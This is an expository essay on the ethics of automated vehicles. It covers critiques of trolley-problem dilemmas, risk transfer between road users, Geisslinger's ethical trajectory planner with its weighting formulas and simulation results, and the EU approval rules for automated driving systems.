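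These uncertainties can change the right answer. Many people would refuse to hit the man if he were certain to die, but might accept a 1% chance of killing him to save five others. A rule that a car must never kill one person to save five doesn't settle whether a 1% or 10% chance of killing that person is acceptable. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their game assumed certainty about who the characters were and what would happen to them, which they call "technologically unrealistic".

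A dilemma case also assumes that the collision is unavoidable but the car has enough control to choose its victim. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, argues that these conditions rarely occur together. If the car's systems have failed, it probably can't choose anything. If they are working and the car is moving slowly, swerving into a wall may only injure the passenger, so the choice is no longer between two deaths. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger, there may be too little time to steer. Himmelreich is tentative because the argument depends on engineering facts. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, gives a plausible counterexample in which a bus swerves into the car's lane on a bridge, and the car can either brake and hit the bus or swerve and hit the side of the bridge.

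Even where a dilemma is possible, earlier decisions often determine whether it arises. The car on the country road was travelling at 72 kilometres an hour, or 20 metres a second. If it can brake at 7 m/s², it needs

20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres

to stop, ignoring any delay before the brakes take hold. A pedestrian who steps out 80 metres ahead presents no dilemma if the car detects them promptly. If the detector misses them until they are 20 metres away, the car will hit them at about 39 kilometres an hour unless it swerves, perhaps into someone else. The car now seems to face a tragic choice, but a better detector would have prevented it.

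Nyholm and Smids argue that the most morally important decisions are made at the planning stage, and that the car's own "decisions" carry them out. The people who plan a car's behaviour have months, can consult engineers, lawyers and the public, and can consider anything relevant, whereas a person at a railway switch has a few seconds and a few facts. Planners also have to consider who will be responsible for a crash, which the trolley problem leaves out. In the Moral Machine's illustration, for instance, the car's brakes have suddenly failed, but players never learn who made or maintained them.

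Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who commented on the Cruise review, has contrasted the trolley problem with the Ford Pinto, a 1970s American car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. Critics accused Ford of rejecting a cheap fix because it would have cost more than the company's estimate of the harm. Nobody at Ford chose a victim, and the car made no decisions. If the critics were right, the moral failure was in a calculation made during design, similar to the taxi firm's calculation about sensors. The Pinto is the better model for most of the decisions that determine whether a driverless car kills someone.

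In *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley*, Smith (2015) recalls using a version of the trolley problem in 2012 to argue that automated vehicle design does not always have one right answer, and that engineers should not presume to know it. By 2015, many engineers openly admitted that their cars would be imperfect, but the trolley problem had come to dominate the discussion. In Justice Everywhere's *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, Himmelreich says that philosophers often followed the agenda set by public discussion.

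The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) warns that confusing thought experiments with reality could delay cars that are safer than human drivers, because people overestimate vivid dangers. This delay is a prediction, but it is easier to see how the confusion misdirects attention. A regulator who asks a company whom its car would sacrifice may get a thoughtful answer but learn nothing about how well the car detects people at dusk.

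### What dilemma cases are good for

Dilemma cases are still useful. Himmelreich himself rejects the common objection that they are too rare to matter, because over enough miles even rare situations will occur, and the software will respond to them in some way. Keeling argues that they would be relevant even if no car ever encountered one. He compares them to the ideal gas law in physics, which roughly describes how pressure, volume and temperature affect one another in real gases, even though no real gas is ideal. In the same way, an unrealistic case can isolate one moral consideration and show whether it matters.

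In one of Keeling's cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. A self-driving car can brake and let the pedestrians die, or it can save them by accelerating into the motorcyclist, who will die. The rule "minimise harm" requires the car to accelerate. Keeling thinks it is allowed to brake, because killing someone is morally different from letting others die. Anyone who agrees has found a flaw in the rule without building or testing a car.

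Keeling also responds to the objection about uncertainty. To choose well under risk, a car's software needs an estimate of how probable each outcome is and some measure of how bad it would be. Dilemma cases can help with the measure, though not with the probabilities. Suppose that braking would expose three pedestrians to a 50% chance of death each, and that accelerating would kill the motorcyclist with 90% probability. Braking leads to 1.5 expected deaths and accelerating to 0.9, so accelerating is better if only the number of deaths counts. But if killing someone is twice as bad as letting someone die, accelerating scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and braking is better. Thinking about dilemma cases might persuade us to include or omit that factor of 2.

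This defence works, though the position it answers is somewhat weaker than Keeling suggests. He directs the motorcyclist case at Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez, who wrote that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm, and that trolley dilemmas are very unlikely to produce the improvements we should expect. Keeling takes them to mean that harm is the only thing that matters morally. But a company can make avoiding harm its main safety goal and still accept limits on how its cars pursue it. Keeling also agrees that dilemma cases won't help anyone make cars better at avoiding harm, and compares the complaint to criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver.

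Nyholm (2023) reports in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that philosophers still argue about the comparison. Much of the disagreement is about emphasis, since Himmelreich concludes only that people overstate the importance of trolley cases relative to ordinary driving. Dilemma cases are a reasonable way to test a proposed moral rule, but a poor guide to what a carmaker should spend its time on.

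### One label for two things

A company that says it makes "ethical AI" could mean that its staff behaved responsibly or that its product follows moral rules. University courses can add to the confusion. In *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*, Burton, Koenig and colleagues (2017) note that engineering students have long studied professional ethics, and argue that they must now also ask ethical questions about machines, such as how a self-driving car should act when either its passengers or people outside are likely to be harmed. Both subjects belong in the course, but a student could easily leave thinking they are the same.

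Some attempts to separate the meanings use labels that are hard to tell apart. For example, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum distinguishes ethics *by* design, *in* design and *for* design, as Wong and Simon (2020) explain in *Thinking about 'ethics' in the ethics of AI*.

| Dignum's label | What it covers | An example for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics by design | Building moral reasoning into the system's behaviour | The software applies a rule about giving way to people on foot |
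| Ethics in design | Engineering and regulatory methods for evaluating a system's ethical implications | A team studies what would happen to bus passengers if driverless taxis replaced their route |
| Ethics for design | Codes of conduct, standards and certification for developers and users | An engineer refuses to sign a misleading test report |

Ethics by design is machine ethics. Ethics for design is mostly engineering ethics, and ethics in design includes engineering ethics along with wider questions about society. The distinctions are useful, but a busy reader is unlikely to remember which preposition means what. "By design" is especially misleading because "privacy by design" usually means that designers should consider privacy from the start. A manager who hears "ethics by design" may well think of careful designers and not realise that the phrase refers to moral reasoning in the machine.

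The term "AI alignment" adds to the confusion. In *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment*, Vishwanath and Slavkovik say that people often use it interchangeably with "machine ethics". They describe machine ethics as the attempt to embed ethical theories in AI, and alignment as the attempt to make AI systems behave as humans intend. The difference matters for safety because a car that passes cyclists at exactly the distance its maker intended is aligned with the maker, even if that distance is dangerously small.

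Loose labels allow a company to answer a demand for one kind of ethics by supplying the other. It could publish admirable rules for its cars when the public wanted to know about its testing, or point to its code of conduct when someone asked why its cars pass so close to cyclists. Wong and Simon add that looking only at a machine's moral reasoning hides causes outside it, such as the poor road design in Tempe, where the brick paving was misleading.

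### Blaming the machine

Players of the Moral Machine answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" The wording makes it sound as if the car chooses. In their paper on the experiment, Awad and colleagues write that people have never before allowed a machine to decide by itself, in a fraction of a second, who should live and who should die. Nyholm and Smids describe similar language in earlier writing on driverless systems as tempting but somewhat misleading.

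Saying that a car "decided" to brake is convenient shorthand, and it does no harm as long as everyone remembers that. But after a serious crash, as Nyholm and Smids point out, people look for someone to hold responsible. If they think the car chose to act as it did, they may blame a thing that cannot apologise or pay compensation. Or they may conclude that nobody is to blame, because the machine cannot be guilty and no human made the choice. This is a *responsibility gap*, where a machine does harm and nobody seems fairly to blame.

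Such a gap can look wider than it is. People at Uber decided how the software would predict paths and that one safety driver was enough, even though nobody chose to have the car hit Elaine Herzberg or classify her as a bicycle. Blaming the car would have shielded those decisions from criticism. Burton and colleagues similarly ask whether audiences of stories from *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator* fear the machines or fear that the people designing them are making the wrong choices.

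The opposite mistake is to treat everything a car does as something an engineer chose. That is roughly true of a hand-written braking rule, but engineers cannot know in advance which pedestrians a learned component will miss. They are responsible for accepting that risk on behalf of others, which can be serious but is different from choosing a victim.

### Choices that nobody sees being made

People usually see a designer's moral choice only in what a machine does. Himmelreich's example is a car approaching a pedestrian crossing with a limited view. A human driver slows down by feel, but a driverless car needs a definite policy, which either engineers write or the software learns. Every car with the same software will follow that policy at every such crossing.

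Suppose each of 1,000 taxis passes 100 such crossings a day, or 36.5 million a year in total. If approaching more slowly prevents one injury in every ten million approaches, it will prevent between three and four injuries a year. If it also takes two seconds longer each time, it will add about 20,000 hours of travel a year. One human driver passing 100 crossings a day would need about 270 years to prevent one injury this way, so no individual driver has much reason to think about it. The company is deciding whether several people will be injured each year, but the decision may look like an adjustment to make the ride smoother.

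Some hidden choices are worse because nobody intends them. Under American law, the damages for a death depend partly on the income the victim's dependants have lost. Himmelreich points out that a company trying to limit its costs therefore has an incentive to make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. Copying human drivers may not help, because studies he cites found that drivers' willingness to give way varies with the age, race and income of the people crossing. A network trained on their driving could learn the same habits without anyone writing a discriminatory rule, and a pedestrian would notice only that the car was slow to stop.

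These choices are easy to miss because they fall between the two fields. An engineer may see an approach speed as a technical setting, and an ethicist looking for moral rules in the software may find none. Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that cars distribute risk between road users even in regular traffic, explicitly or implicitly. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking also distributed risk. A reviewer who checked only whether the car contained an ethical rule could have overlooked the problem, but would have had a good chance of finding it by asking what the delay was for and whom it would put in danger.

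## Dividing risk between people: a design choice carried out by the machine

An automated car is driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. If it keeps well clear of the truck, it passes close to the cyclist, who would be badly hurt in a collision. Giving the cyclist more room moves the car closer to the truck, which is so heavy that a collision would hurt the car's passengers more than the truck's driver. The car will almost certainly get past without touching either, but its software has to choose a position in the lane, and every position leaves some people in more danger and others in less.

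A change that lowers risk for some people and raises it for others is a *risk transfer*. *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* (Menon and Alexander, 2018) discusses a version in which a small car takes the cyclist's place. Human drivers tend to edge away from trucks, so designers could defend the same behaviour in an automated car as normal. It protects the automated car's passengers but puts the people in the small car at more risk. The designers could instead have the automated car drive closer to the truck, whose occupants are better protected, but then they would be deliberately increasing the risk to drivers of certain vehicles. Menon and Alexander think either choice needs an ethical justification.

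A car's position in its lane involves both engineering ethics and machine ethics. The car positions itself at run time, but it follows a rule that people set at design time, and those people have obligations to everyone the rule affects. Menon and Alexander's later paper, *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, makes almost the same distinction and calls the machine's side "implemented ethics".

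### Why a lower total is not enough

In a hypothetical city, 100 people die on the roads each year, 60 in cars and 40 on foot. After automated cars replace human drivers, 80 people die each year, 30 in cars and 50 on foot. Total deaths have fallen by 20 a year, but pedestrian deaths have risen by ten. In their later paper, Menon and Alexander mention an estimate that introducing automated cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers could prevent 500,000 deaths over fifty years. They object that a total like this does not show who dies.

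They argue that designers must explicitly justify a risk transfer even if it lowers the total risk, not that such transfers are always wrong. Compulsory vaccination reduces deaths overall but harms a few vulnerable people, and many countries have accepted it after public debate. The pedestrians in our city had no such debate. They did not agree to the extra risk and may not even know what rule the cars follow. The developers who chose the rule are not personally exposed to its consequences.

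Menon and Alexander also want a justification when a group's share of the total risk rises, even if the group's own risk does not. If deaths in our city had fallen to 20 in cars and 30 on foot, pedestrians would have made up 60% of the dead instead of 40%, even though fewer of them died. This seems much easier to justify because everyone is safer, but pedestrians could still reasonably ask why they had gained less.

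The later paper acknowledges a weakness in the argument from consent. Nobody asked pedestrians to consent to human drivers either, and a pedestrian can't tell how selfish the next driver will be. But unlike a human driver, a company can publish its rule in advance, so it is fair to expect more of the company.

### Four ways to balance risks

The British ALARP rule requires risk to be reduced as low as reasonably practicable, but it does not settle who should bear the remaining risk. Several designs can each meet this standard for overall risk while dividing the risk differently between people, because a measure against one hazard can make another worse. Menon and Alexander note that engineers in the nuclear industry are expected to balance individual risks against each other, but that there is little guidance elsewhere on how to do so. A team may then pick the cheapest design, or the one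 that best fits its own moral views, without recording why.

Menon and Alexander describe four *risk profiles*, general policies for trading one risk against another, to make these choices visible. Under one, *fairness in improvement*, engineers try to cut every risk by the same amount. Under another, *fairness in outcome*, they try to bring every risk to the same level, starting with the greatest.

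Suppose human driving exposes pedestrians to 10 units of risk and passengers to 4, and the engineers can remove 6 units in total. Under fairness in improvement, they remove 3 from each group, leaving pedestrians with 7 and passengers with 1. Under fairness in outcome, they remove all 6 from pedestrians, leaving both groups with 4. The total is 8 either way, so a reader given only the total could not tell the two designs apart.

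Fairness in improvement can change the proportions between people's risks. In the example, pedestrians started with two and a half times the passengers' risk and ended with seven times as much. Menon and Alexander suggest that this kind of fairness suits a machine meant to imitate human behaviour, because the risks would keep similar proportions. To keep the proportions in this case, however, the engineers would have to cut both risks by the same percentage, to about 5.7 for pedestrians and 2.3 for passengers. A safety case that claims "fair improvement" therefore needs to specify which kind.

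The third profile, *long-term risk benefit*, allows more risk now in return for less later. A company might use it to defend releasing cars early so that they improve sooner. Menon and Alexander would accept it only as a refinement of another profile, because the short-term risk may not meet ALARP. The people harmed early on are also unlikely to be the ones who benefit later.

The fourth, *external risk transfer*, accepts more risk from one system to reduce risk in a larger one. An example might be a car that pulls onto a rough verge to let an ambulance through. The benefit can also be something other than safety. For example, software that detects hackers makes a car more secure, but the frequent updates it needs make the car's safety harder to demonstrate. ALARP cannot justify that trade-off because it covers only safety benefits.

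### How a planner can count everyone's risk

A risk profile is a policy for a whole design. To apply it on the road, software has to compare individual paths several times a second. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that does this in four steps, with published code.

First, the software generates many paths that the car could take over the next few seconds, varying its speed and sideways movement. A neural network predicts each nearby road user's most likely path and the uncertainty around it. The software uses these predictions to calculate the probability p that the car would hit each road user at each moment.

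It also estimates the harm H that each party would suffer, on a scale from 0 to 1. H is the probability of a serious injury, which the team fitted to American crash records. It depends largely on how much the collision changes a road user's speed. If road user A collides with road user B, A's change in speed is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 14 m/s hits a cyclist who is going the same way at 4 m/s and weighs 100 kilograms with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 m/s and the car's by only 0.6 m/s. The planner also uses a separate formula for people without a vehicle around them, since the same change in speed hurts them more. It ignores age and gender. The risk to a road user on a given path is the highest value that p × H reaches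 along it.

In the second step, the software sorts the paths by validity. It can choose a path that exceeds the maximum acceptable risk only if no more valid path exists. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger's doctoral thesis (2024), simulates a car behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. The car overtook when there was no maximum but stayed behind the scooter when the maximum was one in ten million, although nobody had written a rule about overtaking.

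In the third step, the software scores each remaining path on risk, comfort and progress towards the destination, with lower scores being better. If no path is valid, it scores the paths on risk alone. In the fourth step, the car follows the path with the lowest score for a fraction of a second, and then the process starts again.

### Two paths and four principles

The risk part of the cost function combines four principles that can favor different paths. In this invented example, path A passes close to a cyclist, and path B gives the cyclist more room but takes the car nearer to a truck.

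| | Path A | Path B | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 4 | 2 | |
| Passenger's risk | 1 | 3.5 | |
| Total risk | 5 | 5.5 | A |
| Difference between the two | 3 | 1.5 | B |
| Risk to the worst-off person | 4 | 3.5 | B |

Minimising the total favours path A, while treating people equally or protecting the worst-off person favours path B. No measurement, however exact, could show which of these principles is right.

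Geisslinger and colleagues combine the principles in one formula. Slightly rearranged, it gives the risk cost of a path as

w_B × (J_B − J_R) + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M.

(The 2022 text misprints J_R as J_B.) The w's are weights, which determine how much each principle counts. With n road users, whose risks are R₁ to Rₙ, the terms are:

- J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n, the average risk, which falls when the total falls. The team calls this the Bayes principle.
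- J_E, the average difference in risk over all pairs of road users.
- J_M = (the largest H)^γ, the worst harm that anyone could suffer. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, reduces the size of this term.
- J_R = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ, where r is a road user's responsibility for the danger, from 0 up to but not including 1.

The third term takes the idea of protecting the worst-off from the philosopher John Rawls, but it measures harm and leaves out probability, so it is a poor guide to lane position. Moving half a metre away from a cyclist makes a collision less likely but hardly less harmful, so J_M might be the same for both paths. The table uses risk instead, which seems closer to what most people would mean by protecting the worst-off.

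The responsibility term makes a person's risk count for less if that person created the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. It also assigns drivers of heavy vehicles a small share of responsibility, however well they drive. Geisslinger and colleagues think weighting risk by responsibility is fair and could discourage pedestrians from stepping out and relying on the car to stop. They keep the responsibility value r below 1 so that everyone's risk still counts.

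This limit is not enough in the formula as printed in 2022, because J_B is divided by the number of road users, n, and J_R is not. With two road users, a person with r = 0.6 has a combined weight of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 in those two terms, so the terms would favour paths that put that person in more danger. Geisslinger warns of this problem in his thesis and removes it by dividing J_R by n.

The thesis also supplies values for w_B, w_E and w_M of 0.53, 0.12 and 0.35, which come from a survey. With these weights, and with risk in place of harm in the third term, path A costs

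0.53 × 2.5 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.35 × 4 ≈ 3.09,

and path B costs about 2.86. The car takes path B and gives the cyclist more room.

Now suppose the cyclist has no lights, and the designers have set r at 0.5 for that offence. With the corrected formula, the cost of path A falls to 2.56 and that of path B to 2.60, so the car takes path A and the cyclist's risk rises from 2 units to 4. If the designers had chosen 0.4, the car would still have taken path B. Geisslinger leaves the values of r to future research, but a company that used this term would have to choose them.

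### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others invented to be dangerous. They gave its principles equal weights and compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the automated car's risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Because most risks were close to zero, they examined the 100 highest for each planner. The ethical planner left the car's risk about the same as the selfish planner did, but exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less risk. In the simulated accidents, however, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to people outside the car. The team attributed this partly to the small number of accidents.

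In his thesis, Geisslinger repeated the test with the survey weights and also tried each principle alone. The table gives the total harm from all the simulated accidents, using the scale from 0 to 1 described above. It separates vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, from the other people outside the car.

| Planner | Automated car | Vulnerable road users | Other road users | Total |
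|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical (survey weights) | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

The ethical planner cut harm to vulnerable road users by more than half compared with the selfish one. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from them to the automated car, but the car took only part of it. Harm to the car rose by 0.51, while harm to other road users, mostly people in other vehicles, rose by 1.07. Geisslinger groups everyone outside the car together, so the large gain for cyclists and pedestrians hides the loss to drivers. The loss may be due to chance because there were so few accidents, but a safety case would have to address it.

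Minimising total risk alone protected vulnerable road users nearly as well as the full combination of principles, and caused slightly less harm overall. Most of the benefit seems to have come from counting everyone's risk rather than from the other principles. Used alone, the principle meant to protect the worst-off left vulnerable road users with more harm than the selfish planner did. A planner that ignores probability may avoid a very unlikely disaster by accepting a likely collision that is only slightly less harmful.

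These figures cannot predict injuries on real roads. The scenarios were so hard that the winning planners in a 2023 competition on the same platform solved only 36% to 50% of them. The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so some hit it from behind. For the same reason, neither test included the responsibility principle.

### Work since then

According to a later paper's summary, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) argued that some of the planner's principles were out of context and could directly oppose each other. The two paths show that the principles can conflict. A weighted sum sets how much of one principle the car gives up for a certain amount of another, but it does not resolve the conflict.

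Other researchers have modified parts of this approach. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) changes the model by Geisslinger and colleagues to try to improve its predictions of where other road users will go. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) applies similar penalties for risk to a car that learns to drive by trial and error. The car has an "ethical" mode that counts everyone's risk and a "selfish" mode that counts only its own.

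Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, point out that two road users can face different risks from the same manoeuvre because they have different information. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may see that driver clearly, while the driver does not know the car is there. Their planner therefore also estimates how well other road users can predict what the car will do. In one simulated merge, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and otherwise waited for a larger gap.

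Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 scenarios with the planner minimising the car's own risk, the risk to others, or the average of the two. Minimising the average raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%, compared with minimising only the car's risk. This is encouraging, since a small sacrifice by the passengers brought a larger benefit to others. Minimising only the risk to others gave the worst overall result, because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making anyone else safer. But the researchers chose by hand how uncertain the other drivers were, and those drivers did not react to the car, so the percentages may be quite different in real traffic.

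The earlier planner's harm formula depends on each party's mass and protection, so Tolksdorf and colleagues are mistaken when they also claim that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. They are right that it ignores differences in what each party can predict.

### Who should set the weights

The software cannot run without weights, so engineers will set them if nobody else does. Engineers are best able to work out what a set of weights would do, but that expertise gives them no special authority to decide how much a cyclist's safety should count against a passenger's.

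Companies have a conflict of interest. Geisslinger cites research in which people agreed that automated cars should minimise overall risk but preferred cars that put their own safety first. A company that wants to sell cars therefore has a reason to favour passengers, who are its customers, over cyclists. Letting each owner choose the weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues consider, would have the same problem because owners would decide how much danger to impose on strangers.

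The public has a better claim, because almost everyone uses the roads. In a book reviewed by Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, Paulo and Kirchmair, who criticised the planner, argue that "we the people" must decide whom self-driving cars save in a dilemma. The case for public involvement is at least as strong for ordinary driving, which exposes far more people to risk than dilemmas do.

Finding out what the public wants is hard, though. In the survey behind the thesis's weights, participants answered nine questions about two strangers facing different probabilities and amounts of harm, without knowing which stranger they might be, an idea also taken from Rawls. The three principles could account for all nine answers from 81% of participants, whereas random answers would fit only about 7% of the time. This is good evidence that the principles capture something people care about. But the survey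 had only 247 usable participants, about 80% of them men and most of them German. They also disagreed widely, so the averages are a compromise that few of them may have favoured. Geisslinger accepts this and suggests asking people in future whether they could live with a proposed set of weights.

Regulators should probably set limits after consulting the public, and companies should choose and publish weights within them. Regulators already do something similar with speed limits, which trade safety against travel time for everyone. The limits would also have to respect existing law, which in Europe restricts some kinds of weighting.

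### What a reviewer needs to find

A reviewer can judge the weights only if someone has written them down. Menon and Alexander propose an *ethics assurance case*, which is structured like a safety case, with claims, arguments and evidence. Its first claim is that the developers followed a code of engineering ethics. If they did not, there is little reason to trust the test results behind the other claims. The remaining claims are that the developers specified how the machine should treat people, that they turned this into a risk profile and then into design requirements, that the finished system meets those requirements, and that someone monitors it after release for behaviour that conflicts with them.

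For each risk, Menon and Alexander want developers to record who is exposed, what causes the danger, and where and when the harm would occur. A collision hurts people nearby immediately, but a traffic jam can hurt a patient in an ambulance several streets away. They also think developers must tell the public about any trade-off made for ethical reasons, so if a car puts passengers before pedestrians, both groups should know. They had not yet tried the method on a working case when they published it.

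The record for a planner like Geisslinger's would have to include every weight, the values of r and γ, the maximum acceptable risk, and the data behind the harm formula. It should also list who approved these values, what alternatives they rejected, and how much harm each group suffered in tests. An entry for the two paths might read, "The passenger accepts 2.5 more units of risk so that the cyclist faces 2 fewer."

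In the thesis, a separate set of weights outside the ethical formula determines how much risk matters relative to keeping the desired speed and staying on course. Geisslinger set these weights by experiment, and the survey did not ask about them. A car that gives too little weight to risk will endanger everyone, however fairly it divides that risk, so the record should include these weights too.

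### Two objections to explicit weights

Some engineers may object that harm estimates are too uncertain to support such fine distinctions. A car has no data on how many people are in the vehicle beside it or where they are sitting. Geisslinger's planner also accounts only for uncertainty about where other road users will go, not for errors in detecting them, so a cyclist whom the cameras miss adds nothing to the calculated risk of any path. Small errors can also change the outcome, and nobody can estimate the risk of a rare collision to within 15%. If the cyclist's risk on path A were 15% higher, at 4.6 instead of 4, the total would be 5.6, and minimising the total would favour path B.

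This is a good reason not to trust a small difference between two totals. Developers can vary the estimates to see whether the car's choice changes, and have the car slow down if it does, which often reduces everyone's risk. A simple rule, such as always leaving cyclists at least 1.5 metres, may also work better than a formula in many situations, because people can check it and know what to expect. But choosing 1.5 metres rather than one also requires judging how much danger to accept for the cyclist and how much for everyone else.

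Company lawyers may have a different worry, which is that if a document shows the company gave passengers more weight than cyclists, an injured cyclist's lawyer will read it out in court. This could well happen, and the risk gives companies an incentive to leave the weights unstated.

However, a planner without stated weights still has implied ones. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, which funded the planner's development, notes in *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly* that even routine path planning implicitly decides who is exposed to more risk. In Geisslinger's simulations, the planner with no risk term effectively gave everyone's risk a weight of zero, and it did more harm to vulnerable road users than any other planner he tested.

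An outsider can also infer something about the implied weights from a car's behavior. If the car regularly takes paths like A over paths like B when nobody is at fault, then in terms of the formula above, it gives total risk at least twice as much weight as the worst-off person's risk. The cyclist's lawyer could hire an expert to run the software through a few thousand such cases. The company would then have to defend those priorities in court without any record of having considered them.

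## What approval rules ask of the maker and of the machine

European law already limits how a driverless vehicle may weigh one person's risk against another's. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving the driving systems of vehicles that operate in a fixed area, run along a fixed route or park themselves. It has clauses on how the manufacturer must work and on how the vehicle must behave.

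### Sorting the European clauses

The technical requirements are in Annex II. Most begin with "the manufacturer shall" or "the ADS shall" (ADS means automated driving system), and these opening words are a reasonable first guide to what each clause is about.

| Point | What it requires | Whose conduct or behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.2(d) | Give the highest priority to protecting human life | The machine's |
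| 2.1.1.1 | If some risk to life is unavoidable, do not weight people by personal characteristics | The machine's |
| 2.1.1.2 | Do not rank people outside the vehicle below those inside | The machine's |
| 2.1.2 | Take road users' vulnerability into account when avoiding or softening a collision | The machine's |
| 2.1.5 | Aim to stop after an accident, and do not resume until checks confirm that the vehicle is safe to operate | The machine's |
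| 7.1 | Show that safety received acceptable consideration during design, and keep the vehicle free of unreasonable risk | The maker's |
| 7.1.1 | Define how much remaining risk is acceptable | The maker's |
| 7.2 | Manage the system's safety throughout its life | The maker's |

A vehicle cannot have legal duties, so the manufacturer answers to the authority for every row of the table. It can breach a requirement through its own work or through how the car behaves. Skipping the hazard analysis breaks point 7.1 even if the car never hurts anyone, and a manufacturer with exemplary records could still break the rules by selling a car that puts its passengers first.

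Under point 2.1.1.2, a car may give a pedestrian's risk the same weight as a passenger's or more, but not less. If Mercedes had really adopted "save the one in the car" as a ranking, it could not have had such a car approved under this regulation. None of these clauses mentions how many people are in danger, and the size of a group is not a personal characteristic, so the text leaves open whether a car may hit one person to spare five.

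Point 2.1.5 predates the Cruise accident by a year and seems to cover that kind of situation, but it might not have helped. After an accident, the system must aim to perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which means slowing to a standstill in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. Cruise could have argued that pulling over was such a manoeuvre. The checks before driving on concern the state of the vehicle, and the clause does not mention checking whether anyone is underneath.

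The clauses that apply to the maker leave much to its judgment. A footnote to point 7.1.1 gives a suggested limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. A fleet of 1,000 taxis running twelve hours a day would drive 4.38 million hours a year, so at that rate it would cause one death about every 2.3 years. The fleet would have to run for 30 million hours without a death, or nearly seven years, to show with 95% confidence that it met the limit. Makers need approval long before that, so they have to rely mostly on simulation and tests.

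*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the Commission's research centre, describes even this limit as only an example. A maker can choose another measure if it compares its vehicle with a similar human-driven service, such as taxis for a driverless taxi or buses for a shuttle. Accident data do not separate competent, careful drivers from the rest, so the guide suggests that a maker could set a stricter target to compensate.

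The regulation defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a comparable manually driven vehicle. As Menon and Alexander pointed out, such a total can hide a rise in pedestrians' risk. Annex III, on how authorities assess compliance, partly addresses this by also requiring the maker to show that risk does not increase in any safety-relevant scenario. When a pedestrian crosses in front of a car, nearly all the danger is to the pedestrian, so any added danger to pedestrians should be visible in that scenario's risk. A shift of risk within one scenario, as between the cyclist and the truck, could still go unnoticed.

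The current consolidated text dates from 24 March 2026, when *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* took effect. That regulation changes some definitions and adds an Annex V on automated parking, but it does not change Annex II, so the clauses on human life are the same as in 2022.

Annex V limits self-parking cars to 30 km/h and requires them to avoid every collision with anyone in their path, which should make dilemma cases very rare. But the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object" used in the tests, defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A manufacturer that chose a standing six-year-old could pass the basic tests without showing that the car would stop for a crawling baby. The authority can demand extra tests, but someone there has to think of testing for that case.

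### Vulnerability and personal characteristics

Points 2.1.1.1 and 2.1.2 seem to conflict over age. Age is a personal characteristic, but it also affects vulnerability, since an 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to die from the same impact.

One way to reconcile the clauses is to separate how people travel from who they are. A cyclist is vulnerable because a bicycle has no metal shell, whoever is riding it. Geisslinger's planner follows this distinction, but the regulation does not keep to it. It lists wheelchair users among the road users to detect, and its provisions on automated parking include special attention to children and prams.

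A better reading is that the ban on weighting covers only an "unavoidable alternative risk to human life", whereas vulnerability matters to the whole strategy for avoiding collisions or making them less severe. So a car may slow down near a school because children run into the road, but if it cannot avoid hitting either a child or an adult, it may not choose between them by age. The wording supports this reading, since the ban uses "shall not", while vulnerability only "should" be taken into account.

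It is hard to say where ordinary driving ends and unavoidable risk begins. A car between a truck and a cyclist always puts somebody at some risk. The ban would govern almost every position in the lane if any risk to life were enough to trigger it, but almost nothing if it required near-certain death. A car could then routinely give old people more room at a young cyclist's expense. The official guidance from Ciuffo and colleagues does not address any part of point 2, and neither does a later addendum on testing by Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025).

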